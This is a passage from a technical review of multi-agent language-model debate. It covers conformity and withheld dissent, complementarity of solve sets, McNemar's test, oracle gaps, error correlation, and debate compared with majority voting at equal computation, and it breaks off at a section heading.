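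On 373 MMLU-Pro questions, 36 discussions drifted without recovering. Regenerating a turn once when drift was detected reduced this to about 28, which suggests that chance played a part. Feedback from a fourth agent reduced it to 25.

Agents don't always keep changing their answers in longer discussions. By the end of Batra and colleagues' twelve-round debates, agents were rarely changing their answers, and 94 to 99 per cent of the groups that had initially disagreed were unanimous. Those agents chose from fixed options or gave a number, so they had less room for gradual changes than agents editing a summary.

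### A model of withheld dissent

Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, model how conformity and correction interact. Each agent has a private belief and makes a public statement, and each of these is either right or wrong. Agents see only one another's statements. Four probabilities determine what they do, and the letters have different meanings from those in the earlier formulas:

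- c is the withholding rate, the chance that an agent that disagrees with the visible majority states the majority's answer anyway.
- a is the internalisation rate, the chance that an agent that has withheld its view also adopts the majority's answer privately.
- ρ governs reconsideration. An agent that states its own belief reconsiders it with probability ρd, where d is the share of visible statements that contradict it.
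- r is the chance that an agent that reconsiders reaches the right answer.

Suppose that almost everyone is wrong and one agent is right. If that agent speaks up, it leads ρr others to the right answer on average. It also sees unanimous dissent, so it abandons its own right answer with probability ρ(1 − r). The difference is the net correction rate:

γ = ρr − ρ(1 − r) = ρ(2r − 1)

If the agent withholds its view, it corrects nobody and loses its right belief with probability a. Right beliefs therefore spread when (1 − c)γ is greater than ca, which means that c must be below the critical rate

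c* = γ / (γ + a)

For example, let a = 0.5, ρ = 1 and r = 0.8. Then γ is 0.6 and c* is 0.6/1.1, or about 0.55. If agents withhold dissent 30 per cent of the time, the gain from speaking up is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 and the loss from withholding is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, so the minority with the right answer grows. If they withhold it 70 per cent of the time, the gain is 0.18 and the loss is 0.35, so the minority shrinks.

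A group that starts with a wrong majority can therefore recover if c is below c*. Above c*, it usually ends in a wrong consensus unless nearly half its members were right at the start. A large group that starts with a right majority should reach the right consensus at any withholding rate, as long as γ is positive. Conformity then helps the group, because the agents who give way are mostly wrong.

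If reconsidering leads to wrong answers more often than right ones, γ is negative, and a single wrong answer can spread even through a group that agrees on the right one. With r = 0.4 and the other values unchanged, γ is −0.2, and a wrong answer can spread if agents withhold dissent less than 29 per cent of the time. Withholding dissent more often would therefore protect the group.

Mansuri and colleagues tested the model with nine language models, mainly on tasks where each agent held part of the evidence and the information they all shared favoured a wrong answer. They asked for each agent's private answer in a separate query. On three of four benchmarks, discussion helped less as the withholding rate rose relative to c*, and the pattern on the fourth was unclear. When the program forced agents to state the majority's answer, the gain from discussion almost disappeared. When it made their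 private answers public instead, only GPT-4o-mini of the four models tested gained more from discussion, because the other three already gave the same answers in public and in private.

An agent's private answer does not prove what it believes, but some evidence from inside the models also suggests that agents can give in without abandoning their original view. *Silent Dissent* (2026) reports that, on two-step questions, agents stating the majority's answer still represented the intermediate fact behind their own earlier answer, but cautions that this does not show they believed it. Qwen3.5-4B gave in far less often when it could see its earlier answer (8 per cent of questions) than when it could not (89 per cent).

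The model of withheld dissent predicted outcomes well for groups in which the majority started with the right answer, but it underestimated how often groups recovered when the majority started out wrong. Those recoveries came from agents sharing new evidence, and the model doesn't include such sharing. The model also assumes that an agent never changes its belief unless it sees dissent, so it leaves out changes that come from answering again. In the experiments, GPT-4o-mini changed its private answers whether or not it saw dissent.

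### When every agent starts with the same right answer

If all agents agree on the right answer, conformity cannot make the first one give it up, because there is no other answer to adopt. False information can do so only if it arrives later, for example in a document that one agent retrieves, in flawed reasoning for the right answer, or in a critic's false objection. Drift is possible if the program continues the discussion after everyone agrees, but on a question with fixed options, some agent still has to change its answer first.

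Re-answering needs no disagreement or outside information, so it is the most likely source of that first change. How often it changes answers to questions that an agent consistently solves is unknown. Hao and colleagues' main experiment left out questions on which all five copies agreed, and their wider test on GPQA-Diamond did not separate right answers from wrong ones. An agent that almost always solves a question should rarely change its answer on a second attempt, although a prompt to reconsider could make that attempt less reliable than a fresh run.

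When one agent makes a mistake, the others are likely to keep the right answer. In Wu and colleagues' logic puzzles, agents that started in a majority with the right answer ended with it more than 97 per cent of the time. In a group of five with one mistaken agent, each of the other four would see three peers who agreed with it and one who didn't. Hao and colleagues found that agents in this position gave up 6.3 per cent of right answers. If the four decided independently at that rate, there would be about a 2 per cent chance that at least two would follow the mistaken agent and change the result of the vote.

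If each agent had a 1 per cent chance of making a mistake, at least one of the five would do so in about 5 per cent of discussions. The group would then lose the right answer over the next round in roughly one discussion in a thousand. This figure could be lower, because the 6.3 per cent comes from questions on which the agents already disagreed, or higher if copies of one model tend to make the same mistake together.

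## Measuring whether two systems solve different questions

A group that is no more accurate than one agent could still be useful if it solved questions that the agent misses. This is hard to establish because two runs of the same agent also solve somewhat different questions.

### Solve sets

A system's *solve set* is the set of items it answers correctly. For two systems, the *intersection* contains the items both solve, and the *union* contains the items at least one solves. Two solve sets are *complementary* if each contains items that the other system reliably misses.

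*Can AI Models Direct Each Other?* (Liu, 2026) compared two ways of fixing faults in real software. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 planned and reviewed the work without access to the code, and the cheaper GPT-5-mini carried it out. In the other, Sonnet worked alone. In results from March 2026, the pair solved 32 of 50 tasks and Sonnet alone solved 29.

| | Single agent right | Single agent wrong | Total |
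|---|---|---|---|
| Pair right | 28 | 4 | 32 |
| Pair wrong | 1 | 17 | 18 |
| Total | 29 | 21 | 50 |

Between them, the two systems solved 33 tasks, one more than the pair solved on its own. Both solved 28, only the pair solved four, and only Sonnet solved one. Liu suggests that the four tasks only the pair solved needed a systematic search through several files, and that the one only Sonnet solved needed repeated debugging. But each system tried each task only once, so the table can't show whether either would get the same result again.

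### McNemar's test

McNemar's test checks whether two systems that attempted the same items differ in accuracy. It ignores the items that both solve or both miss, because these favour neither system. If the systems are equally accurate, each remaining item is equally likely to have been solved by either one. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one.

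Liu's systems differed on five tasks, with one system solving four and the other solving the fifth. Five coin tosses have 32 equally likely outcomes, and 12 of them are at least that uneven (two with all five tosses alike and ten with four alike). If the systems were equally accurate, the probability of a split at least this uneven would therefore be 12/32, or 0.375. This is the exact two-sided p-value, and it is too high to establish a difference.

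Even a 5 to 0 split would give a p-value of 0.0625, so a comparison needs at least six differing tasks to fall below 0.05. A 12 to 3 split, which has the same ratio as Liu's, would give 0.035. If the systems kept differing on one task in ten, it would take about 150 tasks to find 15 that differ.

The test compares the two systems' accuracy, not which items each one solves. If each system solved 20 items that the other missed, the p-value would be 1, even though the systems might be strongly complementary. A very low p-value could mean that one system is better on every kind of item, in which case the other adds nothing.

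Running each item several times makes a comparison more sensitive. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* gives the example of 164 programming problems, of which the models solve about half. With one run per problem, two models compared on the same problems must differ by about 8 points for the difference to be significant. Averaging over enough runs lowers this threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

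### Two runs of one agent

Suppose an agent always solves 60 of 100 items, solves another 20 half the time and never solves the last 20. The table shows what two runs of this agent produce on average.

| Items | Solve probability | Both runs right | Only first right | Only second right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
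| 100 | | 65 | 5 | 5 | 25 |

Each run solves 70 items, including five that the other misses. The union is 75 items, so combining an agent with itself appears to add five points.

Real agents behave the same way. *ReFold* (2026), which tests methods for shortening the record an agent keeps of its work, ran seven configurations twice on the same 50 tasks.

| Configuration | First run | Second run | Only first | Only second | Union |
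|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compact, 16k | 38 | 35 | 5 | 2 | 40 |
| Recall, 16k | 27 | 24 | 7 | 4 | 31 |
| Mask, 16k | 17 | 25 | 5 | 13 | 30 |
| Compact, 64k | 38 | 37 | 3 | 2 | 40 |
| Compact + ReFold, 64k | 37 | 39 | 2 | 4 | 41 |
| Base, 256k | 37 | 39 | 3 | 5 | 42 |
| ReFold, 256k | 39 | 37 | 5 | 3 | 42 |

On average, two runs of one configuration differed on nine tasks, while Liu's two different systems differed on only five out of the same total number of tasks. The comparison is rough because the tasks and models were different, but it means that chance alone could explain a 4 to 1 split. Liu also warns about such variation, after two identical set-ups solved five and four of the same ten tasks.

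The effect remains when few items are uncertain. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) ran a small coding agent eight times on 128 tasks. The agent solved 10 tasks every time, 35 sometimes and 83 never. A single run solved about 25 tasks, and the variation between runs implies that each of two runs would solve about seven tasks that the other missed. In *Unsatz* (2026), a benchmark of scientific discovery, repeat attempts by two agents succeeded in 49 of the 70 cases where the first attempt had succeeded, and in 16 of the 250 where it had failed.

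The union of an agent and a group should therefore be compared with the union of two runs of the agent. Repeated runs can also show which differences between systems persist. *MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) ran 12 models three times with each of five harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools. On average, the four harnesses made for everyday users scored 0.05 points below a very simple one, but some models did much better or worse with a particular harness. On tasks where the agent had to ask a user for information, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 10.3 points higher with the OpenHands harness than with the simple one, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 10.7 points lower. Both effects went in the same direction in all three runs.

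Differences in accuracy make it harder to measure whether two systems solve different questions, as an older comparison shows. In *Diversity Empowers Intelligence*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024) combined ten different agents' solutions to 300 software faults and, separately, the solutions from ten runs of each of three agents.

| Source of the solutions | Average of ten | Union of two | Union of ten |
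|---|---|---|---|
| Ten different agents | 26.6% | 36.3% | 54.3% |
| Ten runs of Agentless | 20.4% | 24.7% | 34.7% |
| Ten runs of Aider | 21.7% | 27.0% | 38.0% |
| Ten runs of Moatless | 15.9% | 21.3% | 35.3% |

Different agents had by far the largest union, but they were also more accurate individually. The union of ten was 2.0 times the average accuracy for different agents and 2.2 times for repeated runs of Moatless. The solutions for the ten different agents also came from the public leaderboard, where the agents used for repeated runs scored 5 to 11 points higher than they did in those runs. Different agents probably do cover more faults than repeated runs, but these figures overstate the difference.

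### A measure that allows for chance

Running each system several times helps only if the analysis uses each system's probability of solving a task, instead of counting the task as solved after one success. On *CWE-bench* (2026), a set of 250 security repairs, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded at least once in four attempts on 33 tasks that GPT-6 Astra failed all four times. The reverse happened on 17 tasks. But a system with a 0.2 chance of solving a task fails four times in a row 41 per cent of the time, so GPT-6 Astra may be able to solve some of those 33 tasks.

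A better measure starts with each system's solve probability on every item. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the two probabilities for item i, then

complementarity = average of max(aᵢ, bᵢ) − the larger of average a and average b

The first term is the accuracy we would get by giving each item to the system more likely to solve it. The second is the accuracy of the system that is better overall. The difference is zero when one system is at least as good as the other on every item, including when the two are identical.

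Suppose a group always solves the same 60 items as the agent in the 100-item example and always misses the same 20. Of the 20 items that the agent solves half the time, the group always solves ten and never solves the other ten. Both systems average 70 per cent. If we take the higher of the two systems' probabilities of solving each item, the average is 60 + 10 + 5 = 75 per cent, so their complementarity is five points.

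The union of one agent run and one group run is also 75, the same as the union of two agent runs. The second agent run retries all 20 uncertain items, which makes up for the ten that the group solves reliably. With a perfect check on finished answers, adding the group is therefore no better than running the agent again. The group adds five points only if someone knows in advance which items to give it.

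Researchers have to estimate the probabilities, which biases the measure upwards. When two systems are equally good on an item, one will usually do better by luck, and the formula takes the higher result. The next table shows the average estimate for two copies of the example agent, whose true complementarity is zero.

| Runs of each copy | Average of the larger estimate | Better copy's observed average | Apparent complementarity |
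|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0 | 71.3 | 3.7 points |
| 5 | 72.5 | 70.6 | 1.9 points |
| 10 | 71.8 | 70.4 | 1.4 points |
| 20 | 71.3 | 70.3 | 1.0 point |

Even with 20 runs of each copy, a false advantage of one point remains. Adding runs reduces this bias slowly, but using separate runs for choosing and scoring removes it. Researchers use the first set of runs to choose a system for each item, breaking ties with a coin toss, and to choose the better system overall. They then take all the scores from the second set. Two identical systems score 70 per cent on average whichever copy is chosen, so the expected difference is zero. Fresh runs also remove regression to the mean when researchers sort items by difficulty.

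Using five runs of the agent and five of the group for choosing would give an estimated complementarity of about 4.8 points, compared with the true value of 5.0. The estimate is slightly low because luck in the first set of runs sometimes leads to the wrong choice. Researchers can also swap the two sets, repeat the calculation and average the results, so that every run is used in both steps.

### Right answers that a group has but doesn't choose

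One agent in a group may have the right answer while the others outvote it. *Oracle accuracy* is the share of items for which at least one available answer is right, whichever answer the group chooses. The *oracle gap* is oracle accuracy minus the group's actual accuracy.

Bertalanič and Fortuna measured both for their teams of ten agents. The worst case was Ministral on the arithmetic problems of GSM-Hard, where at least one agent had the right answer at the end of the debate on 53.0 per cent of questions, but the vote was right on only 20.7 per cent. The table also shows results for agents that revised their answers alone.

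| Model, on GSM-Hard | Debate: oracle | Debate: vote | Debate: gap | Alone: oracle | Alone: vote | Alone: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5% | 58.8% | 5.7 | 70.3% | 61.0% | 9.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 53.0% | 20.7% | 32.3 | 67.0% | 48.3% | 18.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.7% | 39.3% | 9.3 | 54.7% | 41.0% | 13.7 |

Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute the oracle gap mainly to agents giving up right answers to conform, but for Qwen and Llama, the gap was larger among agents that had no peers to conform to. Debate narrowed the gap for these models because it left fewer questions on which any agent was right, not because the vote was more accurate, so a small gap is not necessarily a good sign.

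On multiple-choice questions, oracle accuracy also includes lucky guesses. If ten agents guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right 94 per cent of the time. The gaps of 14 to 24 points that Bertalanič and Fortuna found on MMLU-Hard therefore don't show that their teams had worked out the answers. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested models on 79 graduate-level science questions with and without answer options. At least one model got each question right when options were given, but there were ten that no model got right without them.

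Bertalanič and Fortuna also compared debate with revising alone item by item on GSM-Hard, counting each question once for each of three runs.

| Model | Both right | Only revising alone right | Only debate right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.3% | 5.6% | 3.4% | 35.6% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 15.0% | 33.3% | 5.7% | 46.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.3% | 6.7% | 5.0% | 54.0% |

In 100 of 300 cases, Ministral succeeded only by revising alone, and in 17 it succeeded only through debate. In 56 of those 100 cases, most of the ten agents were right in the first round of the debate, so a vote then would have given the right answer.

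The 17 cases are weaker evidence that debate solves problems that revising alone can't, because a second run of revising alone would also have solved some problems that the first run missed. Counting how often this happens across the three runs of revising alone would show how many of the 17 to expect by chance.

### Why a union is only a ceiling

A union counts an item as solved if either system solves it, but a user with two different answers still has to choose one. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DIANOIA*, separate the two steps:

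accuracy = coverage × selection efficiency

Coverage is oracle accuracy. For a group that chooses among existing answers, selection efficiency is how often it chooses a right answer when one is available. When Ministral agents debated, coverage was 0.53 and selection efficiency was 0.39, which multiply to an accuracy of 0.207. When the agents revised alone, coverage was 0.67 and selection efficiency was 0.72, for an accuracy of 0.483.

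Combining two systems can solve fewer tasks than using the better one alone if the user has no reliable way to choose between their answers. If a user of Liu's two systems picked at random on the five tasks where they differed, 2.5 of those choices would be right on average, for a total of 30.5 tasks. The pair, which was the better of the two systems, solved 32 alone. To reach the union of 33, the user would need a check that always recognised the working solution, such as a complete set of software tests.

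An imperfect check recovers only part of the union. Zhang, Yao and colleagues had a language model review each proposed fix and choose the best. With ten different agents, this raised the success rate from the agents' average of 26.6 per cent to 35.7 per cent, about a third of the way to the union of 54.3. Going from five agents to ten raised the union by six points, from 48.3 per cent, but raised the reviewer's result by less than one point, from 35.0. Choosing a system before it has answered can be even less effective. Chen tested four methods of doing this, and none reliably beat the best single model.

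The ceiling applies to choosing among existing answers, but a debate can also produce new ones. In the arithmetic example from Du and colleagues, three wrong answers became three right ones. On GSM-Hard, one round of debate raised the oracle accuracy of Qwen's agents from 39.7 to 66.3 per cent. When the agents revised their answers without debate, it rose to 70.0 per cent, so they could find new right answers without discussion.

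### How strongly errors overlap

Two systems can miss the same items because both make many errors or because they find the same items difficult. The most useful published measure for separating these causes is the correlation between the systems' errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use it to calculate how often both are wrong:

P(both wrong) = e₁e₂ + ρ√(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂))

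Here e₁ and e₂ are the error rates, and ρ is the correlation. The systems share only as many errors as chance would produce if ρ is zero, and they miss exactly the same items if it is one. Subtracting the result from one gives the oracle accuracy of the two systems together.

In the example with two runs of one agent, each run is wrong on 30 per cent of items and both are wrong on 25 per cent, so the correlation between their errors is (0.25 − 0.09)/0.21, or 0.76. A correlation below one therefore isn't evidence that two systems differ. The proper reference is the correlation between two runs of the same system.

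In Liu's counts, the correlation between the pair and the single agent is 0.80. In the seven repeated configurations in *ReFold*, it ranges from 0.30 to 0.73. Debate and revising alone have a correlation of 0.81 for Qwen and 0.76 for Llama, but only 0.25 for Ministral. Ministral's value is low partly because debate and revising alone differ greatly in accuracy. Even if debate had solved only items that revising alone also solved, the correlation could not have exceeded 0.53.

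A lower correlation between two models doesn't guarantee that they share far fewer errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on true and false claims, using simple classifiers to read each model's judgement from its internal activations. Pairs from different model families had an average correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.36 for pairs within a family. The share of false claims that both models accepted was almost the same, at 8.9 per cent across families and 9.8 per cent within them. With a second type of classifier, this share was slightly higher across families than within them.

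The formula shows that a weaker partner can cancel the benefit of diversity. If two systems are each wrong 20 per cent of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both are wrong on 9.8 per cent of items. Replacing one with a system that is wrong 25 per cent of the time lowers this only to 9.5 per cent, even though the correlation falls to 0.26.

Error correlation counts two wrong answers as a shared error even when they differ. This does not affect a union, but it matters for a vote, where wrong answers win more easily if they are the same. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) propose a measure for such cases, CAPA, which compares the options that models choose and adjusts for the agreement expected from their accuracy. They found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language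 Models* (2025) reports the same trend, as well as more agreement on wrong answers between models from the same company.

For three or more systems, error rates and pairwise correlations aren't enough to calculate oracle accuracy. Suppose that systems A, B and C are each wrong on half the items and that the errors of every pair have a correlation of zero. Each pair could be wrong together on a different quarter of the items, with no system wrong on the last quarter. At least one system is then right on every item, so oracle accuracy is 100 per cent. With the same error rates and correlations, each system could instead be the only one wrong on a different quarter, with all three wrong on the last. Oracle accuracy is then 75 per cent.

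Chen found such a difference in a test of 67 models. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 per cent, while a statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3 per cent. Measuring the oracle accuracy of a larger group therefore requires counting the items that every member misses.

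## Discussion compared with voting and with one agent given the same computation

A discussion uses far more computation than a single answer. If five agents each answer a question and then revise twice, the model runs 15 times, and each revision also processes the other agents' responses. When such a group beats one agent answering once, the extra answers alone may explain the improvement. A fair test gives the single agent a similar amount of computation, either for several independent answers and a vote or for one longer piece of reasoning.

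Sajjadi Mohammadabadi converts a debate into the number of independent answers that would use the same number of tokens:

n = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

Here K is the number of agents, T is the number of times each one answers, including the first, and r is the share of tokens in one independent answer that the model writes rather than reads in the prompt. The first term counts the answers, and the second adds the peer responses that the agents read. With five agents, three answers each and an r of 0.2, n is 15 + 8 = 23, so the debate uses as many tokens as a vote among 23 answers.

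The group and the baseline don't always have to use exactly the same amount of computation. If a baseline that used less does as well as the group, the discussion wasn't worth the extra computation. But to show that discussion helps, the group has to beat a baseline that used at least as much computation as it did.

### Fourteen comparisons with a vote

Choi and colleagues tested five copies each of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on seven benchmarks. Averaged over the 14 model-benchmark pairs, a single run was right 67.0 per cent of the time, a majority vote among five answers 74.7 per cent and a two-round debate 71.5 per cent. Voting on the five answers before any discussion gained 7.7 points over a single run. The debate then lost 3.1 of those points, leaving a net gain of 4.5 (the figures differ slightly because of rounding).

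The results varied widely between pairs. Debate scored below the vote in seven pairs, above it in six and the same in one. More than half of the average loss comes from Qwen on simple arithmetic, where the vote was right 99 per cent of the time and debate 76 per cent. Without that pair, the average loss is 1.6 points.

The arithmetic result still helps explain why discussion may add little to a vote on easy questions. A single Qwen agent got 81.4 per cent of these problems right, and its mistakes were scattered enough for a vote to correct almost all of them, which left almost nothing for discussion to improve. With the larger Qwen2.5-32B, the differences nearly disappeared. Debate scored 94.0 per cent on GSM8K and the vote scored 94.3. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings, debate scored 86.3 per cent and the vote 86.7.

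### Why discussion can leave individual accuracy unchanged

Choi and colleagues explain the weak results with a model of how agents update their beliefs. Each agent has a weight for every possible answer, and it gives an answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total weight. After each round, the agent reads the group's answers, including its own, and adds one to an answer's weight each time that answer appears.

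Suppose an agent has a weight of 3 on the right answer and 1 on a wrong one, so it answers correctly with a probability of 0.75. It then reads five answers, each of which is right with the same probability. On average 3.75 of them are right, and the agent's expected new probability is

(3 + 3.75) / (4 + 5) = 0.75

The probability does change in any particular discussion, rising to 8/9 (0.89) if all five answers are right and falling to 5/9 (0.56) if only two are. These changes cancel out on average. Mathematicians call a sequence whose expected next value always equals its current value a *martingale*. Discussion makes some agents more likely to be right and others less likely, but it does not change the expected accuracy of an individual agent.

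The result needs a symmetry condition: an agent's probability of being right must equal the average probability among the agents whose answers it reads. If the agent has a total weight of A and a probability p, and it reads n answers that are right with an average probability of q, its expected new probability is

(Ap + nq) / (A + n)

This equals p only if q equals p, as it does when all the agents start with the same weights and read all the answers. The two differ when a strong agent reads answers from weak ones. With A = 4 and n = 5, an agent that is right with probability 0.9 would fall to 0.73 on average if the answers it read were right with probability 0.6. Choi and colleagues also extend the theorem to unequal agents, for which a combined measure of the group's belief stays constant on average.

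Neutrality follows almost directly from the model's assumption that agents count answers and ignore arguments, so a careful proof carries no more weight than a guess. Choi and colleagues found that the average accuracy of their five agents stayed nearly flat over the rounds, as the model predicts. The heavy losses among Bertalanič and Fortuna's Ministral agents on GSM-Hard don't fit the model.

### Why the group can lose when its members don't

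As in the earlier example of three agents, a vote can become less accurate even when the individual agents don't. Five independent agents that are each right 90 per cent of the time give a correct majority in 99.1 per cent of cases, but the majority's accuracy falls back towards 90 per cent if discussion makes their answers correlated. If all five gave the same answer half the time and answered independently otherwise, the majority would be right in 94.6 per cent of cases.

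| Each agent is right | Majority of five independent agents | Majority if all five always agree | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 31.7% | 40% | +8.3 |
| 60% | 68.3% | 60% | −8.3 |
| 75% | 89.6% | 75% | −14.6 |
| 90% | 99.1% | 90% | −9.1 |
| 99% | 99.999% | 99% | −1.0 |

The table assumes that the group is right only when at least three agents are. Compared with independent voting, moving together lowers the group's accuracy most on questions of intermediate difficulty. The loss is small on questions that agents almost always get right, because it can't exceed the chance that a single agent is wrong. Moving together helps on questions that agents usually get wrong, because a vote among independent agents would make the wrong answer even more likely to win.

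The belief-updating model produces this loss too. With starting weights of 3 and 1, a vote among the five first answers is right 89.6 per cent of the time. After one round of discussion, a vote among the new answers is right 86.7 per cent of the time, though each agent's expected accuracy is still 75 per cent. The vote gets worse because the agents have all read the same five answers, so an unlucky first round lowers every agent's chance of being right.

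Agents converging on the same answer could account for most of Qwen's loss on arithmetic. If the agents had kept their accuracy of 81.4 per cent but always agreed, the group's score would have fallen from 99 to about 81 per cent. It actually fell to 76 per cent, so some agents may also have become less accurate.

### Giving right answers more influence

Discussion would raise accuracy if right answers influenced agents more than wrong ones. Choi and colleagues tested three ways of achieving this with Qwen2.5-7B. One used the answer key to stop any agent from changing a right answer, which raised average accuracy after five rounds from 70.8 to 82.9 per cent. Nobody has the key in practice, and the method also benefits from luck, because an agent that guesses correctly once keeps that answer.

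The two practical versions used the majority answer in place of the answer key. When agents kept any answer that matched the previous round's majority, accuracy after five rounds was 75.2 per cent. When they adopted the majority's answer 30 per cent of the time, it was 75.8 per cent. Both versions made debate more accurate, but a plain vote scored 76.9 per cent with much less computation.

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, prove that debate can beat a vote under different assumptions. In their model, agents try to infer the *concept* behind a question, roughly the correct way to understand it, and they treat their peers' responses as evidence about that concept. The proof assumes that:

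- the true concept makes right answers more likely than any other concept does;
- the question itself fits the true concept best, and no agent rules that concept out;
- the agents' responses are independent once the concept is fixed;
- at least one first response fits the true concept better than any other.

A response that fits the true concept well can then outweigh several that fit it poorly, so one good argument can spread through the group. It is reasonable to assume that first answers are independent, but this is doubtful once agents have read one another's work, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that copying would violate the assumption. The theorem also can't apply to questions that the vote always gets right, because it guarantees a strict improvement, which is impossible there.

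Hu and colleagues had seven copies of a model debate for up to ten rounds, both to judge other models' answers and to answer reasoning questions. The table shows five of their 22 comparisons. LLMBar tests whether a judge can tell which of two responses follows an instruction, and BIG-Bench is a collection of reasoning tasks.

| Model and benchmark | One answer | Vote of seven | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
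| Gemini 2.0 Flash, LLMBar | 76.7% | 77.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LLMBar | 65.6% | 66.2% | 69.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, BIG-Bench | 81.7% | 81.5% | 82.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BIG-Bench | 74.4% | 76.6% | 72.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, BIG-Bench | 78.7% | 81.8% | 74.0% |

Debate beat the vote in 15 comparisons, tied in one and lost in six. Thirteen of the 15 gains are smaller than the standard errors that Hu and colleagues report, and the two exceptions are the LLMBar results in the table. The debates could also use many times as many answers as the vote, so the gains don't show that discussion was the best use of the computation. On BIG-Bench, Qwen and Llama did worse after debating than with one answer. Hu and colleagues attribute the weak results on this benchmark to high initial agreement, which leaves little for discussion to improve. This is a better explanation for a lack of improvement than for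 a loss of nearly eight points.

Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, argue that the two theorems are compatible because they describe different situations. When agents are alike and every answer counts equally, discussion neither helps nor hurts, but when one response carries unusually good evidence and the other agents recognise it, discussion corrects errors. Only experiments can show how often real debates fit the second case.

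### Weighting answers by confidence

Agents could use confidence as one signal of a good answer. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, extend Choi and colleagues' model so that each agent states its confidence and its peers give more weight to confident answers. They prove that expected accuracy then rises from round to round if confident answers are right more often than less confident ones.

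In the earlier example, suppose right answers add 1.2 to an agent's weights and wrong ones add 0.8. The agent's expected probability of being right rises from 0.75 to 0.79 in one round. If agents are more confident when they are wrong, so that the two numbers are swapped, the probability instead falls to 0.71. Zhu and colleagues note that language models are often overconfident, so they used reinforcement learning to train the agents to state their confidence accurately and to use their peers' stated confidence.

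The trained agents' debates scored above a majority vote in 15 of 16 comparisons. The gains were at most 3.9 points on benchmarks used in training and 1.5 to 6.2 points on the two benchmarks not used in training. Some of the gains may come from training rather than discussion, but Zhu and colleagues don't report a vote among the trained agents without discussion, which would help separate the two. On GSM8K, a fairly easy benchmark for Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary debate scored 84.7 per cent, while the vote and a single agent each scored 90.8. Debate with confidence avoided this loss but scored 91.0, only 0.2 points above a single agent.

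Zhu and colleagues also tried starting debates with more varied answers, by sampling ten and picking five that included as many different ones as possible. This raised the share of questions on which at least one agent started with the right answer from 79 to 91 per cent for Qwen, and from 74 to 90 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. On easy questions, though, the method introduces mistakes. If nine of the ten answers are right, the five will include the wrong one. Debates that began this way beat the vote on most benchmarks, but on the full MMLU they scored about two points below it with both models.

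### The PACE audit

Results like these depend heavily on what researchers compare a group with. In November 2026, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined the published tables of nine studies, which cover 516 multi-agent configurations, and sorted their single-agent baselines into four categories.

| Category | What the single agent may do | Average advantage of the group |
|---|---|---|
| A | Answer once | −3.2 points |
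| B | Answer several times and combine the answers, usually by a vote | −5.1 points |
| C | Use the same limit on a named resource, such as thinking tokens | −1.2 points |
| D | Use whichever amount of computation gives a comparable cost, read from a curve of accuracy against cost | +2.0 points |

The rows come from different sets of studies, so the gap between categories B and C doesn't show that a vote is a stronger baseline than one agent given the same computation. Both comparisons in category D come from one study by Wunderlich and colleagues.

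The clearest evidence comes from 318 cases in which a study compared the same group with both a single pass and a sampled baseline. The group beat the single pass in 123 cases, but in 53 of those it did not beat the sampled baseline. Only about 15 of those 53 gains over the single pass were large enough to distinguish from chance, so most of them may never have been real. The group also beat the sampled baseline in the other 70 cases, although in some of them it used more computation.

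Across categories B and C, groups failed to beat the baseline in 74 per cent of comparisons. A statistical model that allows for differences between studies estimates that a group lowers the odds of a right answer by about 18 per cent. If the baseline were right 75 per cent of the time, the group would be right about 71 per cent of the time. For a new study with the same baseline, the model's predicted range is wide, from about 64 to 77 per cent, so a group could still do better than the baseline.

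These averages don't represent multi-agent research as a whole. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi chose the first five studies without a search protocol, six of the nine were designed as sceptical audits, and one study supplies 180 of the 516 configurations. The count of gains that disappeared is more useful than the average, because it comes from keeping the group the same and changing only the baseline.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran a new experiment with Llama 3.1 8B on 250 questions from MMLU-Pro. Five copies debated for three rounds, using 19,571 tokens per question, and were right 56.7 per cent of the time. A vote among 16 independent answers used 13,982 tokens per question and was right 58.1 per cent of the time. Debate thus scored 1.5 points lower (before rounding), with a 95 per cent interval from 6.5 points lower to 3.5 points higher. The experiment rules out a large benefit from debate but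 doesn't show that debate does harm.

After debate, all five agents agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4 per cent of questions, compared with 2.4 per cent for five independent answers, so the agents had converged on errors as well as on right answers. In a control condition where agents read messages about other questions, debates scored 55.0 per cent, only 1.7 points lower than debates with relevant messages.

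### The same budget for thinking

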